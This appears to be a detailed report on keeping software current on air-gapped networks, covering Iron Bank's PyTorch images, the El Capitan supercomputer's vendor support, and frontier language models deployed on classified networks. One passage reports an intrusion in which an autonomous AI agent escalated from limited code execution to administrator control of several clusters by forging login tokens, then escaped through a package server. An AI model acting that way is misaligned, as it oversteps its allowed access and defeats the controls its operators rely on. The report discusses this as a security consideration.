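Against an attacker with no inside help, month-old software behind an air gap is probably safer than fully updated software on a machine connected to the internet. The air gap cuts an outside attacker's direct path to a flaw and removes the ordinary route for getting stolen information out. It also protects against flaws that nobody has discovered yet, which patching cannot do.

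The protection is much weaker against people who already have access. The DoD Office of Inspector General told the contractors in reply that a disgruntled employee could connect an infected device to an isolated workstation. Many people have some access to a network as large as SIPRNet, and its outer safeguards may also be weak. In a 2019 follow-up audit, the office found that Army, Navy and Air Force officials had not corrected earlier problems with the safeguards at SIPRNet's access points.

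How much an air gap helps depends on the flaw. A browser flaw that requires the user to visit a malicious website is almost harmless on a network with no route to the web. A Linux kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine is as useful to an insider there as anywhere else. Flaws in programs that open imported files are particularly serious, because the laboratory itself brings in the outside files they open. A laboratory with too few reviewers could reasonably fix the kernel, the GPU driver and the software that loads models and packages before the browser.

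AI agents that write and run code on a laboratory's machines are also insiders. Sonatype describes an intrusion in which an autonomous agent could at first run code in one small part of a cluster. In under 13 hours it gained administrator control of several clusters, mainly by creating and reusing valid login tokens. The agent got out through a server that fetched software packages from the internet.

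An air gap would have closed that way out, which is a reason to isolate the network. According to Sonatype, the agent did not exploit a vulnerable open-source component, so patching would have done little to stop it. But an agent that could not obtain valid tokens might look for an unpatched flaw instead. Even with an air gap, the laboratory needs both tight control over credentials and current software.

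### AI and the volume of patches

AI models have become good at finding software flaws, which gives developers more to fix. In its June 2026 review, the DoW Office of Inspector General describes a model that found more than 10,000 high-severity and critical flaws during testing and created working attacks on every major operating system and web browser. The office does not name the model's developer. It also does not give the number of patches that followed, so the figure does not show how much extra work an isolated laboratory would have.

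The import-delay formula can be used to estimate the effect. The average number of publicly known flaws still open on the high side equals the number of fixes released per day times the average delay in days. Suppose developers release two security fixes a day for software the laboratory uses. With the monthly schedule's average delay of 29 days, about 58 known flaws are open at any time. If AI doubles the number of fixes, the total rises to 116. To bring it back to 58, the laboratory would have to halve the delay to 14.5 days while reviewing twice as many fixes.

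Reviewers may not keep up with incoming fixes. If 50 arrive each month and reviewers can handle 40, the backlog grows by ten a month and reaches 60 after six months. A new fix of ordinary priority would then wait one or two months longer than the formula predicts. The inspector general describes similar backlogs on military networks, which build up through missed testing, deferred approvals and uneven installation.

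The same review also concludes that attackers can now target a newly known flaw within hours instead of weeks, though it offers no measurements. On a connected network, a patch installed after a few days may therefore be too late. An isolated network that imports updates monthly already had known flaws open for weeks, so the main change for its staff is in who can exploit them. An insider who could not have written an attack alone might now get one from a model, and an agent on the cluster might write its own.

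The same abilities could shorten the review. The National Academies lists checking code for defects and vulnerabilities among the tasks AI tools can perform, and a laboratory could run such a tool on the low side before each transfer. This might cut a 14-day review to a few days if reading and testing the code took up most of that time. It would save much less if most of the delay came from waiting for an official's approval.

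## Iron Bank: the Pentagon's approved copy of PyTorch

A US defence programme that needs PyTorch can look first in Iron Bank, the Defense Department's repository of software that has already gone through security scans and some review, instead of examining the public release from scratch. Iron Bank is part of Platform One, an Air Force organisation that provides development tools and platforms across the department. The repository offers more than 1,000 containers, according to Iron Bank, and is free to contributors and users because the department pays for it.

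### Containers and images

A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so it runs the same way on different machines. A machine starts a container from a stored copy called an image. An image for GPU training typically holds a small Linux system, Python, PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries.

Engineers describe an image in a text file called a Dockerfile. Its first instruction names a base image, often just an operating system, and later instructions add software to it. A flaw in the base therefore appears in every image built on it. Once the base's maintainers fix the flaw, the maintainers of those images can remove it by rebuilding them.

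### From submission to monitoring

Anyone may contribute to Iron Bank. Under the checklist in Iron Bank's *Getting Started*, a contributor first fills out a form, and the Iron Bank team then creates a repository for the image. The contributor supplies a Dockerfile and a manifest, which lists each file to download from the internet with its checksum. The Dockerfile must start from a base image that Iron Bank has already hardened, or changed to reduce the ways an attacker could exploit it. DISA's *Container Hardening Process Guide* (2022) recommends removing packages the program doesn't need, closing unused network ports and not running the program as root, the account with full control.

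An automated pipeline then downloads the listed files, compares their checksums with the manifest and builds the image without internet access. The build can still get packages from PyPI and a few other public repositories through a proxy, according to Iron Bank's *Understanding the Pipeline*. DISA wants contributors to separate the download from the build so that staff can repeat the build on classified and air-gapped networks. A site repeating the build there would need its own mirror in place of the proxy.

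Two commercial scanners, Anchore and Twistlock, search the finished image for known flaws. ClamAV looks for known malware, and OpenSCAP compares the configuration with DISA's security guides. The pipeline also produces a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the image's components. Sonatype says the intake process on disconnected government networks usually lacks such an inventory.

The results go into a shared database, the Vulnerability Assessment Tracker. The contributor fixes what they can and writes a justification for each remaining finding, for instance that the program never uses the faulty function. Iron Bank's reviewers check these justifications.

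Under DISA's 2022 guide, an official could then reject the image, approve it, approve it with its current safeguards, or approve it on condition that the contributor dealt with the findings by a deadline. Iron Bank now releases an update as soon as it passes the pipeline, and the contributor can justify the findings afterwards, according to its *ABC/ORAs*. The government still does a detailed review of images in Big Bang, Platform One's standard bundle of software for running a cluster. Iron Bank's *Overview* states that other images can appear without a review of all their findings.

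Publishing first has a security advantage. Under the old procedure, users had to stay on the previous version while reviewers considered an update, and that version might have had worse flaws. The disadvantage is that users may now install an image before anyone has explained its findings.

The pipeline signs each published image, so staff elsewhere can confirm that nobody has altered it. Scans continue every 12 hours. Each new finding starts a clock, with the limits that Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets out:

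| Severity | Justification due | Repair or mitigation due | Number tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days | 1 |
| High | 10 days | 35 days | 4 |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days | No figure |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days | No figure |

### The PyTorch image in November 2025

Iron Bank's public records include several PyTorch images from early November 2025. One issue generated by the monitoring system, *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, tracks an image with PyTorch 2.6.0 and CUDA 12.6. It lists 12 new findings, five of low severity and seven of medium. They are in glib2 (a general-purpose library), systemd (which manages services on Linux), and pip (the Python package installer), not in PyTorch itself.

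The 12 entries describe six flaws at most. One systemd flaw accounts for five of the entries, because Anchore reported it for four related packages and Twistlock reported it once. None looked urgent. The highest estimated likelihood of exploitation was 0.165 per cent, for a flaw in glib2, and none was marked in the issue as already under attack.

A second Iron Bank issue with the same title covers an image for machines without GPUs and lists 33 new findings. Thirty of them come from ten flaws in binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs, and each flaw has three entries. Counting scanner findings is therefore a poor way to compare two images.

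PyTorch 2.6.0 may have had known flaws even though it isn't on these lists. The issues cover only new findings, so they would omit any that reviewers had already accepted. The scanners also look for security flaws, which don't usually include bugs that make a GPU routine return slightly wrong numbers. Such a bug could matter more to a laboratory training a model than anything on either list.

When the issue appeared, the image's PyTorch version was also more than nine months old and three minor versions behind. PyTorch's developers had released version 2.6 in late January 2025 and the newest version, 2.9, on 15 October. They had moved on to patching version 2.7 in April. The second issue labels 2.6.0 "EOL" (end of life) and includes a request to update it if possible. Iron Bank requires contributors to submit updates no later than the day of public release, but the image had missed three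 minor releases.

PyTorch 2.6.0 also appeared in other Iron Bank images. *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch (arm64)* tracks it for Arm processors, and *chore(findings): opensource/rapids/rapids-pytorch* tracks it combined with RAPIDS, NVIDIA's data-processing libraries. The RAPIDS image had one new critical finding, about a compliance rule rather than a catalogued vulnerability.

A laboratory with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which need CUDA 12.8 or later, probably could not have run the image. The image would have worked on older chips, but it would already have lacked nine months of improvements when the laboratory began its own import. An average transfer under the monthly import schedule described earlier adds 29 days, so the software would have been about ten months old on arrival. Because the transfer would have caused less than a tenth of that delay, a faster cross-domain solution would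 have helped very little.

These records describe images as they stood in November 2025, and the maintainers may have updated them since. They also don't show what classified sites were running. Iron Bank is available only at Impact Level 2, which is for unclassified information, so a classified site that wants an Iron Bank image has to transfer a copy to its own network. It could instead build PyTorch itself or import NVIDIA's container. According to the U.S. Air Force, one electronic-warfare software unit uses Platform One for unclassified work and another platform, Cloudworks, on SIPRNet.

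### Authorising a process instead of a version

An Iron Bank image doesn't come with an authority to operate (ATO), so each programme has to judge the image by its own criteria and obtain an ATO for its own system. Iron Bank provides evidence for this, including the scan results, the justifications and the SBOM. DISA also requires the programme to run the image on a platform that meets the department's security design, because a container relies on its host for many protections.

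Reciprocity means accepting another organisation's security assessment instead of repeating it. Ping Identity (2026), which sells login software, said in a press release that Iron Bank's approval of its containers would reduce "redundant security evaluations" and shorten deployment across the department. The company's claim goes further than Iron Bank's own documentation. A second programme can reuse the evidence, but its authorising official can still reject the image.

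A conventional authorization to operate (ATO) is based on an assessment of a system at one point in time, and a significant change may require another. This suits a system that changes every few years better than one that follows PyTorch's releases every eight weeks.

A continuous ATO (cATO) addresses the problem by authorising the organisation that develops and runs the software. DoD's *Software Modernization Implementation Plan FY25* (covering fiscal years 2025 and 2026) defines it as the state in which an organisation's security is mature enough to make traditional assessments redundant. To qualify, the organisation needs continuous monitoring, active defence against attacks and a secure software supply chain.

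Suppose a laboratory with a cATO wanted PyTorch 2.12.1 for its fix to the attention routine. The authorising official would already have accepted the platform, the team and the tests that every release must pass. Staff could run those tests and install the new version without asking the official for another approval. The official would track measures over time, such as how many serious flaws were open and how long repairs took.

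This would shorten the import delay if most of the review time was spent waiting for a signature. It wouldn't speed up the transfer, and the official would be monitoring out-of-date results unless staff also imported new vulnerability data regularly.

### Changes in policy during 2025 and 2026

According to the department's plan for 2025 and 2026, developers "continue to struggle through approval processes and red tape" to get common development tools. To make continuous authorisation (cATO) standard practice, DoD planned to designate more platforms for it and to train authorising officials in "leveraging and trusting cATOs". The word "trusting" suggests that some officials were still reluctant to rely on them.

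Other tasks in the plan would help people who write software on classified networks. The department intended to publish standards for secure containers and to offer its shared code repository, web.git.mil, at the secret level. It also wanted ready-made configuration files for setting up systems at Impact Level 6. The department doesn't always finish planned tasks on time. It completed 27 of the 41 tasks in the previous plan, carried over 12 and merged two with other tasks.

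In October 2026 the Army was preparing another attempt to speed up approval. Its Project Gatekeeper will use AI to examine vendors' code in an isolated environment before the software joins the Army's network (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*). The isolation protects the network from code that nobody has checked yet. The Army will also need to measure how often the AI misses a flaw, because a faster review saves little time if officials have to repeat it.

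Iron Bank itself was still accepting new products in February 2026, when Ping Identity announced that it had received approval. Because the service is free, small programmes can use it easily, but its upkeep depends on the department continuing to pay.

### Is the image hardened or merely vetted?

The essay *Iron Bank*, published on a personal website, argues that "vetted" would be more accurate than "hardened". It asks who does the vetting, and whether they examine the software, its authors, the person who submitted it or the finished image.

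For a typical Iron Bank image, engineers harden the operating system underneath PyTorch by changing its settings and removing parts of it. Scanners check PyTorch itself for known problems, but the process doesn't require anyone to read its code.

"Vetted" is an even better word when a vendor has Verified Publisher status, because the pipeline then scans the vendor's finished image instead of building it. According to Iron Bank, several of the checks can't stop publication. A poorly written Dockerfile produces only a warning, and the pipeline reports findings that lack a justification for information only.

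The complaint about old software is harder to answer in PyTorch's case. Chainguard points out that any fixed build accumulates findings as it ages and that newer packages resolve most of them. Chainguard sells competing container images, so it has a commercial reason to stress this, but the point is correct. According to the essay, Iron Bank rebuilds its images every night, which can bring in operating system fixes. But a rebuild doesn't move PyTorch to a new version unless someone changes the version in the image's files. An image can therefore have a fairly current operating system and a PyTorch release that its developers no longer patch.

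Accepted findings are easier to defend, because the flaws in the PyTorch image were unlikely to attract attackers, and engineers who repaired every one at once would have had less time for serious problems. Still, under the present deadlines, a low-severity finding from 5 November 2025 could have stayed open until 31 October 2026, by which time PyTorch's developers had released six more minor versions. If an image fails the criteria, Iron Bank marks it non-compliant but leaves it available. Deleting it could break systems that depend on it. Users can see the mark, though busy programmes may ignore it.

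The strongest argument for Iron Bank is that it saves organisations from repeating the same work. If 20 programmes use the PyTorch image, they can all use one written explanation of the systemd flaw, although each must still check that the reasoning applies to its own system. Contributors also save effort because an image can inherit justifications from its base image. The files and scan results are public, so an outsider can see that the PyTorch image was out of date.

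Iron Bank's signature lets a classified site confirm that an image came from the pipeline and that nobody changed it on the way. But the signature would still be valid if an attacker had tampered with the official package before Iron Bank downloaded it.

An isolated laboratory could adopt the method without relying on Iron Bank's choice of version. For example, it could use NVIDIA's July 2026 container, which included a pre-release build of PyTorch 2.13. This software is much newer than the November 2025 image, but the laboratory would have to assess the findings itself. It could also update the PyTorch image in Iron Bank and maintain it there, which would benefit other programmes too. Either way, the laboratory would need to make someone responsible for submitting each new version, because Iron Bank's rule on prompt updates did not keep the PyTorch image current.

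## El Capitan: vendor engineers inside a classified supercomputing centre

An isolated network also needs engineers who can repair its computers, which Iron Bank does not supply. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California solves this by having its suppliers' engineers work on site. Livermore's largest machine, El Capitan, runs on a classified network. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it with processors from the chip maker AMD. Livermore is one of three laboratories, along with Los Alamos and Sandia, that look after US nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy.

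El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025), and it mainly runs simulations that help keep the weapons stockpile secure. *The Road to El Capitan*, Livermore's own account of the project by Auten and Epperly, gives its peak speed as 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 quintillion calculations per second. On the standard benchmark, it draws 29.69 megawatts and sustains 1.809 exaflops. That speed made it the second-fastest supercomputer on the November 2026 public ranking, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

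### From solicitation to classified network

In February 2018, Livermore and two other national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Argonne, announced a joint request for bids in a notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2018). They wanted to buy computers and "non-recurring engineering", meaning one-off development work that a customer pays a supplier to do. Paying for this work gave the laboratories influence over products that did not exist yet. GovCon Wire's *DOE issues RFP for supercomputer development projects worth up to $1.8B* reported that the budget was for at least two machines.

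On 4 March 2020, HPE (2020) announced that it would deliver El Capitan with a speed of 2 exaflops. The plan was to deploy it in 2023, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Livermore and HPE to Partner with AMD on El Capitan*.

Engineers from HPE and AMD then joined laboratory staff in working groups, each responsible for one part of the system, such as the network, the debugging tools or the mathematical libraries. The packaging group had to make software from HPE, AMD and the laboratory work together. HPE and Livermore also jointly developed Rabbits, a new kind of storage that sits close to the processors. A former HPE manager told Auten and Epperly that the project had 13 teams and 144 milestones.

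A separate group, the El Capitan Center of Excellence, prepared the simulation programs. Livermore's previous large machine, Sierra, used NVIDIA GPUs, so programmers had to adapt their code to El Capitan's AMD chips. HPE and AMD engineers sat with them at regular hackathons, which gave each team three days to work on its code without distractions. Between hackathons, the centre passed bug reports and requests to the companies, which released software updates in response. Rob Neely, who directs Livermore's weapon simulation programme, said in HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise delivers world's fastest direct liquid-cooled exascale supercomputer El Capitan* (2024) that HPE had helped many code teams in this way.

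Livermore began installing five small "early access" systems in 2021, which gave the programmers real hardware to test on. One of them, rzVernal, had 40 compute nodes (individual computers) and used an earlier model of AMD accelerator. *Level-2 Milestone 7907*, a Livermore report on rzVernal, mentions two similar machines, Tioga and Tenaya, on the laboratory's classified network and its unclassified Collaboration Zone. Livermore could therefore test the new software under classified conditions well before the full machine arrived.

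*El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) gives the dates of the final stages of deployment. HPE staff installed the compute blades, the trays that hold the processors, between March and May 2024. Administrators got access in June, and the first users followed on the Collaboration Zone. HPE ran benchmarks and applications to show that the machine met the contract's requirements, and Livermore accepted it in October. The machine moved to the classified network in March 2025.

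El Capitan spent about nine months on an unclassified network after administrators first logged in. Users ran real work during this period, including a wind-tunnel simulation on 4,096 nodes. The suppliers' engineers could study crashes and logs from the entire machine without seeing weapons data. This access was valuable because some faults appear only when thousands of nodes run together, so the small test systems could not have revealed them.

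### Working behind the fence

Jonathan Gutierrez, an HPE field engineer who had worked at both Sandia sites, told Auten and Epperly that he would stay at Livermore's computing centre after the installation to help with daily operations.

Under Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Security and Site Access Provisions* (2024), a supplier's engineer without a security clearance needs an escort in a Limited Area, a fenced or enclosed part of the site with controlled entry. The supplier must give three working days' notice and estimate how long the job will take. To work there alone or see classified information, the engineer needs a Department of Energy clearance. The employer also needs a facility clearance, which requires a favourable finding about foreign ownership, control and influence.

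The provisions set no deadline for granting a clearance. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's job notice *Maintenance Coordinator*, a Q clearance, which gives access to the most sensitive nuclear information, requires US citizenship and a federal background investigation. A supplier that applies for clearances only after a fault occurs will have to send someone who needs an escort.

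Even a cleared engineer inside the centre cannot plug in a laptop or send a colleague a photograph of an error, as they normally would. The laboratory prohibits using phone cameras anywhere on the site and bans personal devices from the most secure rooms. Outside laptops may connect only to the laboratory's guest network, and tools with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth need approval before they enter a Limited Area.

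Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024) sets out similar arrangements for the laboratory's next flagship computer. These are terms for bidders on a different machine, so El Capitan's contract may differ, but they show in detail what a weapons laboratory expects from a supplier. The three laboratories asked for less in 2020, when they invited bids for CTS-2, a series of clusters built from standard parts.

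| | ATS-5, flagship machine | CTS-2, standard clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who do repairs | Q clearance for on-site support staff | Ordinary site badge, no clearance |
| Length of support | Four years, with an option for years five to eight | At least three years |
| Spare parts kept on site | Enough for two weeks | Enough for one week |
| Separate cluster for testing hardware | Supplier must provide one | Optional |

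For ATS-5, uncleared US citizens may help with the installation if the supplier pays for their escorts. Los Alamos asked for prices on two levels of support. One provides help at any hour, with an engineer on site within four hours of a hardware request. The other covers nine hours a day on weekdays, and the supplier trains laboratory staff to make repairs at other times. Bidders also had to price an option for four resident analysts with Q clearances, two for system software and two for applications.

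Spare parts are easier to plan for than people. The expected number of failures is the number of nodes multiplied by the days to cover, divided by the average number of days between failures of one node. A machine with 10,000 nodes, each needing a new part once every five years on average, would use about 77 parts in two weeks. If failures were twice as common as expected, those 77 parts would last only a week.

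Suppliers estimate failures themselves, which could tempt them to stock too little. Los Alamos deals with this by requiring the supplier to enlarge the store at its own expense if it is too small. For CTS-2, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) told bidders that it would compare their failure estimates with the stock they proposed and judge whether their maintenance plan would "work in practice".

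Removing a failed part may be harder than bringing in its replacement. Suppliers usually want faulty components back, but some components keep data after the power goes off. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told bidders in its *Request for Proposals B640169* (2020) that these might include disks, motherboards, network cards and the baseboard management controllers that monitor each server. Ordinary memory modules don't raise this concern because they lose their contents without power.

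The laboratories need a statement of volatility, which explains what a component retains, before anything that stores data can leave. The part can go back if the supplier provides a way to erase it and laboratory security approves the method. The laboratories told bidders that they preferred to return as many parts as their security procedures allowed. For ATS-5, Los Alamos requires the supplier to destroy storage media to the laboratory's satisfaction, or hand them over on request, when it removes the machine at the end of its life.

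### Help from colleagues outside

An on-site engineer can't know every part of a machine as complicated as El Capitan. Brick Stephenson, an HPE director with five decades in computing, told Auten and Epperly that he was not the expert on any one thing: "I just need to know who to loop in." On a classified system, the specialist he needs may not have the clearance to see the logs.

Los Alamos requires the ATS-5 supplier to make technical staff available by telephone and email. That is enough for a general question, such as which firmware version fixes a known fault, but it helps less with an unfamiliar crash because the specialist would want to see what the machine was doing.

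The alternative is to reproduce the fault somewhere the specialist can see it. Livermore has two unclassified sister systems, Tuolumne and RZAdams, with the same basic design as El Capitan. A programmer who hits a compiler bug while working on a weapons code could write a short program that fails in the same way but contains nothing classified, then run it on Tuolumne. Engineers from HPE or AMD could examine it there and send back a corrected compiler.

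Livermore's staff wrap HPE's compilers in scripts that correct common mistakes and work around known bugs, so researchers can keep working while they wait for a proper fix. According to LeGendre and Bertsch, users can also bypass the scripts and call HPE's compilers directly, which is ideal for reproducing bugs. If the bug still appears, HPE can be sure that Livermore's changes did not cause it.

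Some El Capitan faults can't be reproduced on Tuolumne. Tuolumne has roughly a tenth of El Capitan's processor cores, so a fault that needs most of the larger machine may never occur on it, and a fault caused by a damaged component won't occur on another computer. For damaged hardware, the ATS-5 supplier must provide a stand-alone support cluster where engineers can run diagnostics on suspect nodes, and keep spare nodes equal to at least 1 per cent of that system.

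Livermore also tries to avoid depending on a single product. It has historically aimed to offer at least two compilers with vendor support, so that programmers waiting for a fix to one could use the other. John Gyllenhaal, who leads the compiler team for its most advanced machines, told Auten and Epperly that this has become slightly less effective, because most suppliers now build on the same open-source compiler, LLVM. A bug in LLVM can therefore affect both compilers. The laboratory also supports more than one version of the software that passes messages between nodes.

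### TOSS, Flux and Spack

Livermore maintains much of El Capitan's software itself, so its staff can fix many problems without calling a supplier. The operating system is TOSS, the Tri-Lab Operating System Stack, a version of Red Hat Linux that Livermore created for clusters at the three weapons laboratories. Trent D'Hooge, the system software lead for El Capitan, said the laboratory chose it "to be in charge of our own destiny". Livermore packages, tests and releases TOSS, which D'Hooge expects will let the laboratory run El Capitan for at least ten years.

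El Capitan is the first of the laboratories' flagship systems to use TOSS. The team had to add support for AMD's processors and HPE's network, and it still works with Red Hat on improvements. Because El Capitan runs TOSS, administrators manage it the same way as Livermore's other clusters and can rely on what they already know when they are called in the middle of the night.

Flux is the scheduler that decides which jobs run on which nodes. Livermore led the development of an earlier scheduler, Slurm, but found it poorly suited to newer machines and wrote Flux to replace it. For El Capitan, the Flux team added ways to detect faulty hardware and stop sending work to it. Because the laboratory wrote Flux, it could do this without asking a supplier.

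Spack, also from Livermore, installs scientific software. It finds versions of packages that work together, which PyTorch users also have to do with CUDA and its libraries. It can also reuse a package it has already built instead of compiling it again. On an isolated network, this would let staff build and test a package once and then install it on several machines.

Flux and Spack are open source and have users elsewhere, who find bugs and contribute improvements. NASA and other parts of the Department of Energy have started to use TOSS. The classified machine benefits from this outside testing, even though its own users can't report problems freely.

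Livermore still relies on its suppliers for the software closest to the hardware. HPE provides compilers, its own message-passing software and AMD's ROCm, the counterpart of NVIDIA's CUDA. The suppliers also provide the firmware, and an HPE system architect said even upgrading it is much harder at El Capitan's scale. Livermore tests new software on Hetchy, one of the early access systems, before installing it on the main machine.

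### What an AI laboratory could copy

An AI company could adopt the sister system, the test system and the store of spare parts almost unchanged. It might keep a small cluster with the same hardware outside the air gap and use it to train a public model on public data. Most of the arithmetic would match the company's secret work, so many faults in the libraries and chips would appear in both places. If an unusual feature of the secret design caused a fault, the public training would not reproduce it, and engineers would have to find a non-secret program that did.

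El Capitan's timetable applies less well to a private company. Seven years passed between the notice of February 2018 and the machine's move to the classified network. Standard clusters such as CTS-2 are not much quicker to buy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) dates the first market surveys for CTS-2 to October 2018 and the contract to September 2021. Government purchasing rules account for part of the delay, and a private company could order chips without following them. It would still need time to install the cluster, test it and get its suppliers' staff vetted.

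Nine months of unclassified use would take up a large part of an AI chip's time at the frontier. PyTorch added support for NVIDIA's Rubin chips only about 16 months after its first packages for Blackwell. A company could use those nine months to serve customers or train less sensitive models on the cluster before isolating it. It could probably also manage with a shorter period, because El Capitan was the first machine to use its AMD processor, whereas an AI company usually buys chips that other customers are testing at the same time.

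Livermore gets a similar advantage from Frontier, an earlier HPE and AMD supercomputer at Oak Ridge. HPE's hardware project manager said that discoveries made there benefited El Capitan. An isolated laboratory that buys the same equipment as others will get fixes for faults they reported, but if it orders a custom design for extra speed or security, it will have to find more of the faults itself.

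The weapons laboratories also replace hardware less often. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2023) lists four generations of standard clusters between 2007 and 2026, each bought over four to six years. The laboratories' simulation programs last even longer. Some contain millions of lines of code written over 40 years, so spending several years moving them to a new machine is worthwhile. AI researchers may abandon an experimental training method within weeks, so they can't prepare for a new cluster by perfecting their current programs.

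Los Alamos allows the ATS-5 supplier up to twelve months after public release to deliver new versions of community software such as Linux, though it wants security patches promptly. PyTorch's developers publish six or seven versions in that time. An AI laboratory would need a much shorter deadline in its contract, or enough engineers of its own to integrate new versions.

Finding enough vetted engineers may be the hardest part. Suppose a supplier keeps 20 of them at an isolated site, a quarter leave each year and vetting a replacement takes 12 months. The supplier must then have five more people in vetting at any time. A second site of the same size would double both numbers. Engineers who know the newest chips are scarce, and some could not get a Q clearance because they are not US citizens.

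A private laboratory whose secrets are not classified could not simply ask for government clearances for its suppliers' staff. It would have to vet them under its own rules, which could admit non-citizens but might give it less information about each person. It could train its own staff to replace parts, as Los Alamos would under the weekday support plan. It would then need fewer suppliers' engineers, who would be free for the faults that only they can diagnose.

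## Commercial language models on classified networks

Since 2024, companies that develop frontier models have put some of them on US classified networks. In the two best-documented cases, the company delivered a finished model. Serving means running a finished model to answer users' requests, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Development means creating a new model, including all the experiments along the way. Development, unlike serving, requires software that can change, so a successful classified deployment is weak evidence that a laboratory could develop models behind an air gap.

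### Microsoft's GPT-4 service for intelligence agencies

In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud with no internet connection, on a network that only the US government can reach. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the service went live on 2 May after 18 months of work, which included overhauling an existing supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

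Microsoft moved the model along with what Manson calls the "key elements that support it". She doesn't list them, but a served model normally needs at least a program that loads the weights, another that distributes requests across the GPUs, and a way to verify users' identities.

William Chappell, the Microsoft technology chief in charge of the project, described the model as static. It can use a file that an analyst gives it to answer questions, but it doesn't learn from the file, because its weights don't change. Chappell's reason was secrecy, since a model that learned from one person's questions might reveal them to another. A static model is also easier to maintain, because a version that has passed its tests stays the same until someone replaces it.

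Chappell did not tell Manson who would maintain the service day to day, whether those people had clearances, or how newer models would be added. Any Microsoft engineer who worked on the live system would presumably need a clearance, because the network is open only to the government.

### OpenAI's o3 on Venado

Venado is a supercomputer at Los Alamos that HPE built with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, each of which combines a CPU and a GPU. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another o-series model there. Models in this series reason through a problem at length before they answer. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the system.

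In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of a newer model, o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. OpenAI had its own reason for the guards, because it doesn't publish o3's weights or give copies to ordinary customers. An isolated machine protects the company's model as well as the laboratory's data.

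Scientists at first used o3 for many kinds of research. In August, Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network so that staff could use the model for nuclear weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running there, while NNSA (2025), the agency that oversees the laboratory, named only the o-series. The move cut off several unclassified projects that had been using Venado. Vox reports that this is a major reason the laboratory plans to install two more AI supercomputers in 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

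Los Alamos houses and runs Venado. OpenAI promised that researchers with security clearances would help review proposed uses and advise on safety, but people qualified for that work may not know how to repair the serving software. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos explained in these announcements who would make repairs or how a later model would reach Venado, though another delivery by briefcase is the obvious possibility. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) again mentioned reasoning models on Venado but did not name a version.

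### The agreements of 2026

The War Department's agreements of 1 May 2026 cover eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI. Some reports list seven because Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department already used tools from OpenAI and SpaceX, and the new terms extended them to everyday operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

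The department has published little about what each company will install. Its announcement did not settle practical questions such as which model versions the companies would supply and how often they would replace them. Two months later, Senator Warren objected in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

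OpenAI has given more detail about a separate agreement it made with the department earlier in the year. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI says it will deploy its models only in the cloud and keep cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop". It also runs the "safety stack", the filters and checks around the model, and retains full discretion over it. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, the agreement also allows for running and updating classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses, and cleared OpenAI engineers will support the government directly.

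This is much more than the companies disclosed about the two earlier deployments. OpenAI clearly expects to change part of the system after installation, and it has engineers with security clearances to help. It has not explained how an updated classifier will reach the classified network, or whether new models will get there the same way.

A cloud deployment also adds a supplier, because the developer provides the model but the cloud company owns the machines and has its own engineers and import procedure. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that when OpenAI made its agreement, its models were not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses.

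### How far the classified versions lag

Version lag is the time between a model's public release and its arrival on a classified network. Public dates allow only two measurements.

| Model and location | Public release | Available on the isolated network | Version lag | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Microsoft's intelligence cloud | 14 March 2023 | 2 May 2024 | 415 days | Exact GPT-4 version; date of accreditation |
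| o3, Venado | 16 April 2025 | By 28 August 2025 | At most 134 days | Day of first classified use |
| Later models at either site | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Whether any replacement took place |
| Models under the May 2026 agreements | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Versions and installation dates |

The GPT-4 figure could be too high. If Microsoft installed a later version, such as GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, the lag was about six months.

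Both figures mostly measure the time it took to prepare somewhere to run the model. Chappell's team started in 2022, before GPT-4 was public, and was still building the isolated service when the model came out. Los Alamos received the weights between 15 and 45 days after o3's release, and the rest of the wait was because the lab used Venado for open research before moving it. A second model could reach either site much faster if it ran on the same hardware and the accrediting officials did not restart their review.

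Even within 134 days, OpenAI had released a newer model. Los Alamos described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model on 28 August, but GPT-5 had come out on 7 August.

A static model also ages after installation. If a model arrives D days after its public release and stays for R days, its average age in service is D + R/2. With a lag of 134 days and one replacement a year, the average is about 317 days. Replacing the model every six months would reduce that to about 225 days, nearly the same as keeping annual replacements but shortening the lag to 45 days.

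### What serving, fine-tuning and development need from outside

| Work | What it needs from outside | Public evidence on classified networks |
|---|---|---|
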